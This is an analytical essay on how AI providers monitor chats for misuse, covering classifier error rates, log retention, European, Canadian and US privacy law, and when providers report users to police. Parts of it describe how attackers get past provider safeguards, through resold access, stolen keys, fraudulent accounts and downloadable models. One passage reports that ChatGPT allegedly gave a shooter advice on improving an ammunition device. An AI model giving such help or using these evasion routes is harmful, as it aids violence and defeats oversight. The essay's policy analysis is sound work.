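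Second, the calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but both are likely to wrongly flag the same texts, such as a virologist's questions about how a pathogen spreads. If the second check kept 10% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, about 10,000 harmless conversations a day would remain.

The number of harmless conversations stored also depends on which check triggers storage. If the provider stored every conversation the first check flagged and kept each for two years, it would eventually hold about 73 million harmless ones, compared with about 73,000 if it stored only those the second check also flagged.

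Looking at an account's history can reduce mistakes, because the context may show that a worrying question came from an ordinary laboratory. But it also exposes many more conversations. If each of the 100 people wrongly flagged in a day had 10 conversations a day, reviewers who opened 30 days of each person's history would have access to 30,000 conversations.

A provider can raise the share of correct flags by searching a smaller group in which misuse is more likely. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which it describes as ordinary civilian science. Such a search spares the general public but concentrates scrutiny on people because of where they work.

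### The strongest models under zero data retention

Anthropic's temporary exception to the 30-day rule now also covers Fable 5.2. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic's live classifiers still check all traffic. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exception, which does not mention the Mythos models that only approved partners can use.

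Anthropic acknowledged that the 30-day rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", in a passage quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

OpenAI still offers approved API customers zero retention for its frontier models, with or without Private Safety Processing. It can withdraw a model from this arrangement for a particular customer.

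This vetting probably keeps out many people who would misuse the models, but the published cases suggest two ways around it. Someone can get access through an approved customer that resells it, as the users of the chikungunya platform did. Or an attacker can steal an approved customer's key, and then the provider's promise to that customer also hides the attacker's requests.

Anthropic's planned system would move the logs to the customer, look for signs of stolen credentials and send that customer its flags. A customer whose credentials were stolen has good reason to act on them, but one running a covert platform would receive the warnings about its own users and could ignore them. OpenAI's system also moves the logs to the customer, but it reports at least the category and severity of an alert to OpenAI, which could still close the account.

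### Attackers who switch to downloadable models

Critics of retention can object that determined attackers will use downloadable models. Developers publish these models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without a provider watching. Keeping logs would then put the privacy of millions of ordinary users at risk without recording what the most dangerous people do.

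The threat reports give some evidence that even a complete log at one provider may record only part of a project. A Chinese researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. The Yemeni group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, so it could continue part of its work after Anthropic banned it. OpenAI had noticed attackers combining several models by October 2025. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) added that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform.

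Many capable attackers still go to considerable trouble to use hosted models rather than downloadable ones. The operator of the chikungunya platform came back within days of a ban. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none worked. If downloadable models had met their needs, they would have had little reason to take these risks. Pushing an attacker towards a weaker model can also reduce the help they get, as the bird flu case suggests.

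Monitoring may also slow the improvement of downloadable models. Other developers can train their models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not carry over to the resulting models. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges of this kind to Alibaba, which has released many of its Qwen models for download. Some of that traffic came from a pool of more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and a provider can recognise such a pool only by comparing accounts.

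However, it is hard to tell from the threat reports how many attackers have already switched to downloadable models, because someone who relies entirely on such a model never appears in a provider's logs. The case for logs also weakens as downloadable models improve. Once one of these models can guide a particular kind of attack, a provider's logs will offer little protection against a careful person planning that attack, although they may still help catch a careless one.

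## When does privacy law let a provider read users' conversations?

In the European Union, a provider may search conversations for misuse if it has a legitimate interest in doing so and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that interest. This test is open to argument, especially for health data, suspected crimes and business customers. Regulators in Italy and Canada have ruled against OpenAI, but mostly over how it trained its models. US law gives a provider more freedom to read its own logs and mainly restricts whom it may show them to.

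### Interest, necessity and balance

The GDPR applies to automated scanning as well as human reading. A classifier that scores an email about a diagnosis is processing personal data, even if it stores nothing and nobody sees the text. The provider therefore needs a legal basis for scanning conversations live as well as for logging them.

In October 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, put its *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interests out for consultation. The EDPB says companies should neither treat this legal ground as a last resort nor choose it automatically because it looks less demanding than the others. A company that relies on it has to pass three tests.

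The provider first needs an interest that is lawful, precisely described and real. Anthropic can point to intrusions into actual organisations, so its interest in preventing cyber misuse is clearly real. The published evidence on biological attacks is thinner, but a company presumably doesn't have to wait for a disaster before guarding against one. "Preventing misuse" is too vague a description, because it covers both nerve agents and spam, which justify very different levels of intrusion into users' privacy.

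The interest must also relate to the company's business. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, justify collecting user data by citing an interest in helping the police detect crime. An AI provider can avoid this problem if its aim is to stop its own product from causing harm. Under the GDPR's recitals, a company may also report a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case. But a provider that kept everyone's chats mainly so the police could search them later would probably need a law requiring it to do so.

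The second test is necessity. The provider has to show that nothing less intrusive would work about as well, and it should show this separately for each use of the text. Scoring every message as it arrives is fairly easy to defend, because the provider can't know in advance which messages are dangerous. Storing every message for 30 days is harder to defend, because the stored text helps only with detecting misuse spread over several sessions and with later investigations. Human reading needs a specific reason, such as a flag confirmed by a second check.

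OpenAI's Private Safety Processing searches related conversations while the text stays with the customer. If that works as well as central storage, rivals will find it harder to argue that they must hold the text themselves. Anthropic could reply that some customers are themselves the problem, like the platform in its chikungunya case, and would ignore warnings about their own users. That is a good reason to hold an unknown reseller's data, but it applies only weakly to a hospital. Private users usually have no storage of their own that a provider could use, so the realistic alternatives for them are shorter retention and stricter conditions for storing anything.

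The third test balances the provider's interest against the interests of the people affected. The severity of a mass-casualty attack counts heavily for the provider. The factors on the other side are the intimacy of many conversations, the number of innocent people whose chats a search exposes, and what those people could reasonably expect. Safeguards can tip the balance in the provider's favour, such as using a small group of reviewers, recording every access, and deleting data early.

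A live check for help with weapons of mass destruction would probably pass this test. Some of the retention periods look much harder to justify, such as the two years for which Anthropic may keep even a wrongly flagged chat. Once the company knows the flag was a mistake, it's hard to see what interest still outweighs the user's. It may need the example to correct the classifier, but it could do that with far fewer chats.

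Users can also object to processing based on legitimate interests. The provider must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue processing that particular person's data. It would often have such grounds, because an attacker could otherwise escape the search by objecting.

### Health, politics and suspected crimes

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, including health, political opinions, religion and trade union membership, unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. The email about a diagnosis therefore creates a bigger legal problem for the provider than a question about scanning a network.

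The exceptions fit misuse monitoring badly. Explicit consent works only if people are free to refuse, and a safety check that attackers can refuse is of little use. A user also can't consent on behalf of someone else mentioned in the conversation, such as a sick colleague. The exception for a substantial public interest requires an EU or national law that provides for the processing. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's life, but only when the person whose data the company uses is unable to consent.

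In the Meta case, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Almost any large collection of chats contains such an item.

Providers could respond by citing a 2019 ruling, in which the same court held that Article 9 applies to search engines, but only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, a search engine has to deal with sensitive data when someone asks it to remove a link. An AI company could argue that it isn't looking for health data either, and should have to satisfy Article 9 only when it singles out a conversation. This argument is reasonable for a classifier that looks for instructions to grow a pathogen, but much weaker for one that looks for self-harm or political extremism, because that classifier's score is itself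 information about the user's health or opinions.

Article 10 also restricts data about criminal convictions and offences, which a private company may process only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. It is hard to tell when a suspicion becomes data about an offence. The 2019 ruling treated information about criminal proceedings as covered even if the court never established guilt. A provider flags a user before any authority is involved, so the status of that flag is less certain. A label such as "breach of usage policy" is probably safer than "attempted terrorism", but it won't help if the provider still accuses an identifiable person of a crime elsewhere in the file. National laws also differ, so the answer may depend on where the user lives.

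In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. The amendments would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in AI systems despite efforts to remove them. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, still listed the amendments as a proposal at the end of May 2026. They would help model developers more than safety teams, because a provider would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and an exception for leftover data is poorly suited to a search that deliberately examines every message.

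### When software closes an account

Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it. The company may use special-category data in these decisions only with the person's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

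Refusing one answer is unlikely to affect someone that seriously. Closing an account might, for instance if a freelancer loses the tool and stored files they need for work. Reporting the user to the police after an automated ban would make the effect even more serious.

Bans may still count as automated decisions even if an employee approves each one. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. If OpenAI's staff just follow the severity score in a Private Safety Processing alert, a court could treat the score as the decision.

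Keeping employees from reading conversations better protects the user's privacy, but it also means nobody at the provider can notice that the "attacker" was a chemistry student. The best compromise is probably to have a human read the conversation if the user appeals and agrees to the review. Immediate suspension could still be justified when the danger is serious, as long as the appeal is fast.

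### Telling users and bystanders

A provider has to tell users why it processes their data, on what legal ground, how long it keeps the data and who receives it. It doesn't have to publish its classifiers' thresholds, and doing so would help attackers. But it should tell users that it may keep a flagged chat for much longer, since few would expect this.

The hospital letter may also name a doctor, a relative and another patient who have never used the chatbot. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data from someone else, but makes an exception if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The company must then protect them in other ways, such as by publishing what it would have told them. The exception will usually apply here because the provider would have to identify these people before writing to them, which would be more intrusive than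 not informing them.

A user who discusses a relative for purely personal reasons may be exempt from the GDPR, but the exemption doesn't cover the provider. The relative keeps the right to ask for access or to object. People rarely use these rights over a conversation they don't know about, so the provider's own limits on storage and reading protect them much more effectively.

### Whose search is it when the customer is a company?

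When a company gives its staff a chatbot, the provider is normally the company's processor. It may use the data only on the company's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use.

A provider's search for misuse is hard to reconcile with this arrangement. Anthropic calls itself a processor here, but it decides what counts as misuse and how long to keep flagged chats. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer and to let its own staff read flagged content. Both companies include these powers in their terms for business customers, so a provider could argue that a customer who accepts the terms has instructed it to run the search.

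That argument works for some security measures. The GDPR requires processors to keep data secure, and a search for stolen login credentials protects the customer. The argument is weaker when the provider searches for conversations about biological weapons under its own rules, most customers can't switch the search off, and the provider may ban the customer as a result. The provider is then pursuing its own purpose. The GDPR assigns the roles according to who actually makes the decisions, whatever the contract calls the provider.

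If the provider is a controller for the search, it needs its own legal ground and must answer to the employees directly. The employer also needs a ground for passing their data to another controller, in addition to its ground for any monitoring it does itself. An employer that tells staff only that "our supplier processes your prompts on our behalf" would be leaving out the provider's role as a controller.

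Newer designs divide the roles more clearly. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer holds the logs and receives the flags, so Anthropic is closer to an ordinary processor. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI could also be closer to a processor for the search itself, but it uses the alerts it receives for its own enforcement, so it would probably be a controller for that small amount of data. A good contract would separate the two activities and state who answers an employee's request for access to a flag.

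### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The case began with a software fault on 20 March 2023 that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. The fault may also have exposed users' names, email addresses and some payment card details, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of the breach, starting to train models without first identifying a legal ground, giving people inadequate information, having no system to check users' ages, and not running a public information campaign that the authority had ordered. The first charge concerned logs directly. The training charge concerned them in part, because OpenAI trained on users' chats as well as on text from the web. None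 of the charges concerned searching chats for misuse.

In April 2023 the Garante told OpenAI to stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to choose consent or legitimate interests instead. OpenAI chose legitimate interests and offered an opt-out. A provider that trains its misuse classifiers on real conversations would face a similar choice.

The court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had opened its formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court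 disagreed because the Garante had not yet made a final decision and should have passed the case to Ireland.

The judge examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. PPC Land reports that other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin. That makes the Irish authority the most likely source now of a European ruling on provider monitoring. Critics have often accused it of acting slowly against large technology companies.

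### The Canadian findings

Four Canadian privacy authorities published *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) on 6 May 2026, three years after opening their investigation. The report covers the versions of ChatGPT that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and is mostly about training data. The authorities found that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information from the web and other third-party sources, without valid consent.

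The authorities were less critical of logs, accepting that OpenAI's practices with the information it collected directly from users' chats were necessary and proportional. They treated training on those chats separately, because the service could work without it. OpenAI had shown new users a short, one-time notice that its staff might review chats and use them for training. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia authorities said it had needed express consent. Until April 2024, anyone who opted out through the account settings also lost their chat history, which the authorities called a "deceptive design pattern".

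The four authorities apply different laws, so they reached different results on training with users' chats.

| Authority | Finding on the older models | Position on OpenAI's newer safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | No valid consent | Implied consent is enough if the safeguards continue |
| British Columbia and Alberta | No valid consent | No finding |
| Quebec | Valid consent from account holders and app users, but not from people using the website without an account; default settings broke the law | OpenAI promised to show the notice before a signed-out user's first message |

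Scassa (2026), in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, argues that the federal office used implied consent as a substitute for legitimate interests, a ground that Canadian law lacks. This could also affect misuse monitoring. A European provider can openly weigh safety against privacy, but a Canadian regulator may have to ask whether users implicitly agreed to the search, and an attacker would not have agreed.

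Retention was another concern. OpenAI told the authorities that it kept the chats it used for training for up to three years, after separating them from accounts and filtering them for identifying details. It had no finished retention policy for personal information during the investigation, but has since adopted one that satisfied the federal office, subject to conditions. Quebec's authority still found a breach because OpenAI had not told users all the purposes for which it kept their data.

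The Canadian privacy authorities' investigation into OpenAI covered seven issues, none of which was searching chats for misuse. The authorities did "strongly encourage" OpenAI to have robust measures against uses that break its policies, but they didn't examine how much chat text such measures might require. OpenAI had refused to let them inspect its systems. OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) states that OpenAI will send the authorities quarterly progress reports until it has met its commitments.

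In misuse monitoring, the closest parallel to the practice that the Canadian authorities criticised is the training of classifiers. A live check that discards the text is very different. Reflection AI, however, trained its probe partly on conversations from deployment. A provider that did the same with Canadian users' chats would have to explain why this training needed weaker consent. Making the service safer would be a better reason than improving the model, but it might not be enough.

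### Reading and disclosing under US law

The United States has no general federal law requiring companies to have a legal ground for using personal data. The main federal statute on stored messages, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, prohibits unauthorised access to them. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, it exempts access authorised by the company that provides the service. An AI company can therefore authorise its own staff to read its logs, though it may still face a lawsuit or regulatory action if it has promised users that it won't. The federal wiretapping law, which covers messages in transit, exempts the parties to a communication, and a company whose model is answering the user presumably counts as one.

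The Act is stricter about disclosure. It generally bars covered providers from sharing the contents of communications, and it sets out when the government can compel disclosure. It covers "electronic communication services", which let people send or receive messages, and "remote computing services", which offer the public storage or processing. Congress had email and rented computers in mind, so lawyers disagree about where a chatbot fits.

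Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies fall under at least one definition and that both prompts and replies are protected contents. Pfefferkorn says chatbot exchanges count as communications even though no other person is involved, because US courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications for more than 20 years. Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated search queries as contents. A panel reported by the law firm Perkins Coie also thought many chatbots were probably covered.

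The government's behaviour gives this view some support. A federal agent who wanted a ChatGPT user's data applied for a warrant and cited the Act, although Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have reused a form written for email. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI. OpenAI requires a warrant or equivalent before it gives US law enforcement the content of chats, while xAI also mentions subpoenas in its policy, which are easier to obtain than warrants.

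The Stored Communications Act has a serious gap, because it protects the contents held by a remote computing service only if the provider has no authority to access them for anything beyond storage and processing. A company that reserves the right to train on chats may have given itself that authority, and a broad right to search for misuse could raise the same question. The rules for electronic communication services don't have this condition, but they protect only messages in "electronic storage", which the Act defines narrowly. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes replacing these distinctions with a single warrant requirement for all content.

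The US Constitution may protect chats even where the Act does not. Best Lawyers cites *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court decision that required a warrant for emails held by a commercial provider. The Perkins Coie panel warned that this protection could be weaker if a chatbot passes data through several agents and plug-ins, because more companies can then see the text.

The Act's emergency exception also lets a provider disclose contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider doesn't need a warrant, and the exception doesn't oblige it to report. A user's description of a shooting planned for the same evening would clearly qualify, but three weeks of suspicious questions about viruses might not, because the exception depends on urgency as well as severity.

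Investigators can also obtain logs kept for safety. In the OpenAI case, the agents already knew what the user had typed and wanted to identify the user. Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that entered a similar one. Google faced a comparable situation with warrants for all the phones near a crime scene, which grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants it received, until it changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. An AI company can protect its users in the same way by storing less text, but it would then have less to search for misuse.

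### The New York Times orders

Litigants can obtain logs in civil lawsuits too. The Stored Communications Act generally prevents a covered provider from disclosing the contents of chats in response to a civil demand, as Colorado Lawyer explains. But OpenAI was itself the defendant in the *New York Times*'s copyright infringement lawsuit, and the newspaper wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles.

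On 13 May 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats. The dispute then turned to which chats OpenAI had to produce. OpenAI wanted to search a sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but on 5 January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce the whole sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed.

A Common Dreams opinion piece critical of AI surveillance reports part of Stein's reasoning. The judge considered the users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given their words to a company that kept them in the ordinary course of business. By this reasoning, the more routinely a company stores chats, the less protection a court may give them. Removing names also protects users less in chats than in most records, because people often describe their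 job, town and illness in a single message.

The preservation order did not cover Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention. A court can order a company to keep chats it promised to delete, but it can't make the company produce text it never stored.

### Do safety laws require providers to read prompts?

Several newer laws instead push companies to notice dangerous incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. Companies can sign its code of practice to help show that they comply, and signatories are expected to keep gathering information after a model's release. The code's suggested methods include privacy-preserving logging, user feedback, rewards for finding bugs, and watching public forums, and a company can choose among them.

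California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours. Both laws also require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

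None of these laws requires a provider to read users' prompts. The American reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors less may have less to report. A regulator could still object if a developer promised monitoring in a published safety framework and then failed to do it.

The GDPR lets a company process data to comply with a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU or national law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore don't count, and signing a voluntary code doesn't create a legal obligation. The AI Act does create one, but its duty to track incidents is too general to justify reading any particular person's chats. For most misuse monitoring of European users, the provider will therefore still have to meet the three tests of legitimate interests, and justify each check, retention period and human reader separately.

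## When should a provider report a user to the police?

The law generally allows a provider to report a user who seems about to kill someone, but seldom requires it. Each company therefore sets its own threshold for a police referral, which is a report it makes on its own initiative. OpenAI's threshold became a political issue after a school shooting in Canada in February 2026, because its staff had reviewed the shooter's account eight months earlier and the company had not called the police.

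### From the flag to the shooting

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting. OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

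About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities. Fortune (2026) reports that these employees decided against it, while The Decoder reports that management did.

The threshold at the time was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary did not say which was missing, credibility (how likely the violence was) or imminence (how soon it would happen). The shooting was still eight months away, so a reviewer could have found the risk credible but not imminent.

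Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later.

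The police already knew of her. Mother Jones (2026), a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that officers went to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs. They also once confiscated guns from the home and later returned them, though the authorities say she used other guns in the attack. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment. A report from OpenAI might have made the police look at her again, or they might have added it to her file without acting on it.

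### OpenAI's new criteria

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI published a summary of its policy. A small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and OpenAI might refer a case to the police if the threat was imminent. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 described looser criteria. OpenAI now accepts that there may be a risk of imminent violence even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

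Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when the criteria had changed. O'Leary wrote that work with outside experts had begun "several months ago", so OpenAI may have relaxed its threshold for reporting users before the shooting. If so, reviewing old bans might have led to a report in time. A company can do such a review only if it still has the text. This is a better reason than most for long retention, but it applies only to the few accounts that a person has already judged to be violent.

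OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not reporting the account.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families and victims filed seven lawsuits in California in April, and 30 more plaintiffs joined them in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The complaints go beyond what OpenAI has admitted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that they allege the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", an internal safety team recommended telling the police, and company leaders vetoed this to protect OpenAI's reputation. They also claim the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer.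 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision.

British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September. The province argues that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested that claim, and the shooter's earlier contact with the police makes it hard to prove. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental health care and gun laws. Premier David Eby accuses the company of abandoning mediation.

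In the court's most important ruling for users' privacy so far, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley on 3 December rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions. OpenAI had based its request on British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge found that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

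That finding is narrower than a ruling that the Act never covers chatbots. If other courts went that far, US providers would no longer need the Act's emergency exception, which depends on urgency, and could more easily report a plan that was still months away. Their users would also lose some protection against disclosures unrelated to violence.

*Mother Jones* reported this autumn, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT called an ammunition device the shooter had made "super cute" and gave advice on improving it. If this is accurate, the chatbot should have refused to help long before anyone had to consider calling the police.

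### The investigations in British Columbia

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about its policies and the shooter's exchanges with its applications. When the company did not comply, the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the material. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The investigation is about how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies and whether those replies could influence behaviour, so it may offer little guidance on when a company should call the police.

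The coroner's inquest looks more likely to answer that question, because it can consider what OpenAI, the police and the health services each knew, whereas the lawsuits concentrate on OpenAI. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the inquest will examine systemic problems, including the role of AI.

### Anthropic's referrals

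In Florida, a woman allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company decided the threat was credible and informed the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) relays this account from the local broadcaster WINK News. The police arrested the woman, and prosecutors can now pursue a charge of making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

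The diary explanation matters legally as well as morally. Florida's statute on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person view them. Few people would expect a diary to qualify, but Anthropic's reviewers can read flagged chats. A court might have to decide whether the company's monitoring made a private thought a crime by letting someone else read it.

Another of Anthropic's referrals in 2026, in San Francisco, concerned a threat against the company's chief executive. The user said the threat was a joke. Anyone may report a threat against themselves or a colleague, but a company that assesses threats against its own leaders has an interest in the outcome, so it would be wise to have an outsider check the decision.

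Neither explanation proves that the user was harmless, since someone who was serious could say the same thing. A reviewer who has only the text often can't tell the difference, while the police can at least talk to the user. But the user then has to explain a private conversation to armed officers or, as in the Florida case, while under arrest.

### The case for reporting earlier

Specialists in threat assessment, who try to judge whether a troubled person is likely to attack, told *Mother Jones* that before many mass shootings, several people had each noticed different warning signs. A teacher might have noticed one and a relative another. An AI provider may have the most explicit evidence. Other people can see and report a threatening post on social media, but usually only the provider can see a chat.

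Banning a user is a poor substitute for reporting them to the police. One specialist said people commonly get around a ban and continue planning, and the shooter's second account fits this pattern. A Canadian law enforcement source suspected that OpenAI wanted to limit its corporate risk and was content for the user to move to another chatbot.

A ban also undermines the reason for reporting only imminent danger. If a danger is months away, waiting can make sense because the company may learn more and can still report later. But banning the account removes the company's best chance of learning more. OpenAI gave up that chance when it banned the account after judging the danger too distant to report. If a company leaves the account open instead, the user keeps access to the tool and the company is in effect secretly surveilling them. It is therefore sensible to decide whether to report before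 imposing the ban, under a standard that does not require the attack to be close.

Earlier reporting would not help in every case. The alleged gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how to release the safety on a shotgun three minutes before opening fire, too late for a report to help. His earlier chats had included suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union was busiest. Each has an innocent explanation, but together they are alarming. OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the attack. In Finland, there would have been plenty of time to report a boy who stabbed three girls at his school. According to court documents, he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare.

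### The case against a lower threshold

Most people who write about violence to a chatbot will never attack anyone. They may be writing a crime novel, describing a nightmare or venting about a manager. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to figures *Mother Jones* attributes to OpenAI. If one in a million led to a police report, the police would receive more than 2,500 reports a day.

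Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told the magazine that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms", and that the police have often failed to react properly to real warnings. More reports could make those failures more common, since officers who receive hundreds of weak tips may overlook a good one.

Police visits can also do harm. OpenAI cited the distress that unnecessary police involvement could cause individuals and families. The danger is greatest for someone in a mental health crisis, who may panic when officers arrive. A visit can expose a person's illness, sexuality or immigration status to relatives or the authorities, even if the officers find that nobody is at risk.

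In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) warns that a reporting duty with a low threshold would be hard to confine to chatbots. Technology companies also handle people's emails, text messages and stored documents, so the same reasoning would extend to almost everything people write. Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, rather than by what everyone learned afterwards.

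Referrals also let the police obtain private conversations without a warrant. The US Constitution's limits on searches bind the government, and they normally don't apply when a company searches its own logs and volunteers the results. This exemption is harder to defend if the state orders the company to search. Requiring providers to report what they happen to find is therefore less intrusive and legally safer than requiring them to search.

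A person with violent thoughts may hide them from the chatbot for fear of a police visit. The chatbot then can't suggest a crisis line or try to calm the person down, and the company loses the warning sign. This harm is the hardest to measure. A very low reporting threshold could catch fewer attackers than a moderate one, because users would learn what to leave out.

### Where the two sides disagree

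A rough calculation helps to separate these arguments. Let p be the probability that a flagged user will attack, e the chance that a report prevents the attack, H the harm the attack would do, and C the harm of a mistaken report. A report does more good than harm, on average, if

p × e × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a mistaken report, and reporting an attacker prevents the attack one time in ten. The provider should then report anyone whose probability of attacking is above about 1%. Among users right at that threshold, it would make about 100 mistaken reports for every real attacker it reported. If a mistaken report does ten times as much harm as assumed, the threshold rises to about 9%.

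These numbers are invented, but they show where evidence would help. Supporters of a lower threshold stress the size of H. German's criticism of the police is about e, and OpenAI's worry about distressed families is about C. The effect on people who stop talking doesn't fit the formula well, because it depends on the company's whole policy and how many users hear about it.

For catastrophic misuse, H is far larger, so a much lower probability could justify a report. Imminence is a poor test in these cases because a biological project may take months and the user may never name a date. But a report to the local police may achieve little. An officer can question a teenager about a gun more easily than assess a virology protocol. If the work takes place at a foreign military institute, as in Anthropic's chikungunya case, the local authorities may already support it. Providers need separate criteria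 for such cases, and contacts at agencies with the relevant expertise.

### The comparison with clinicians

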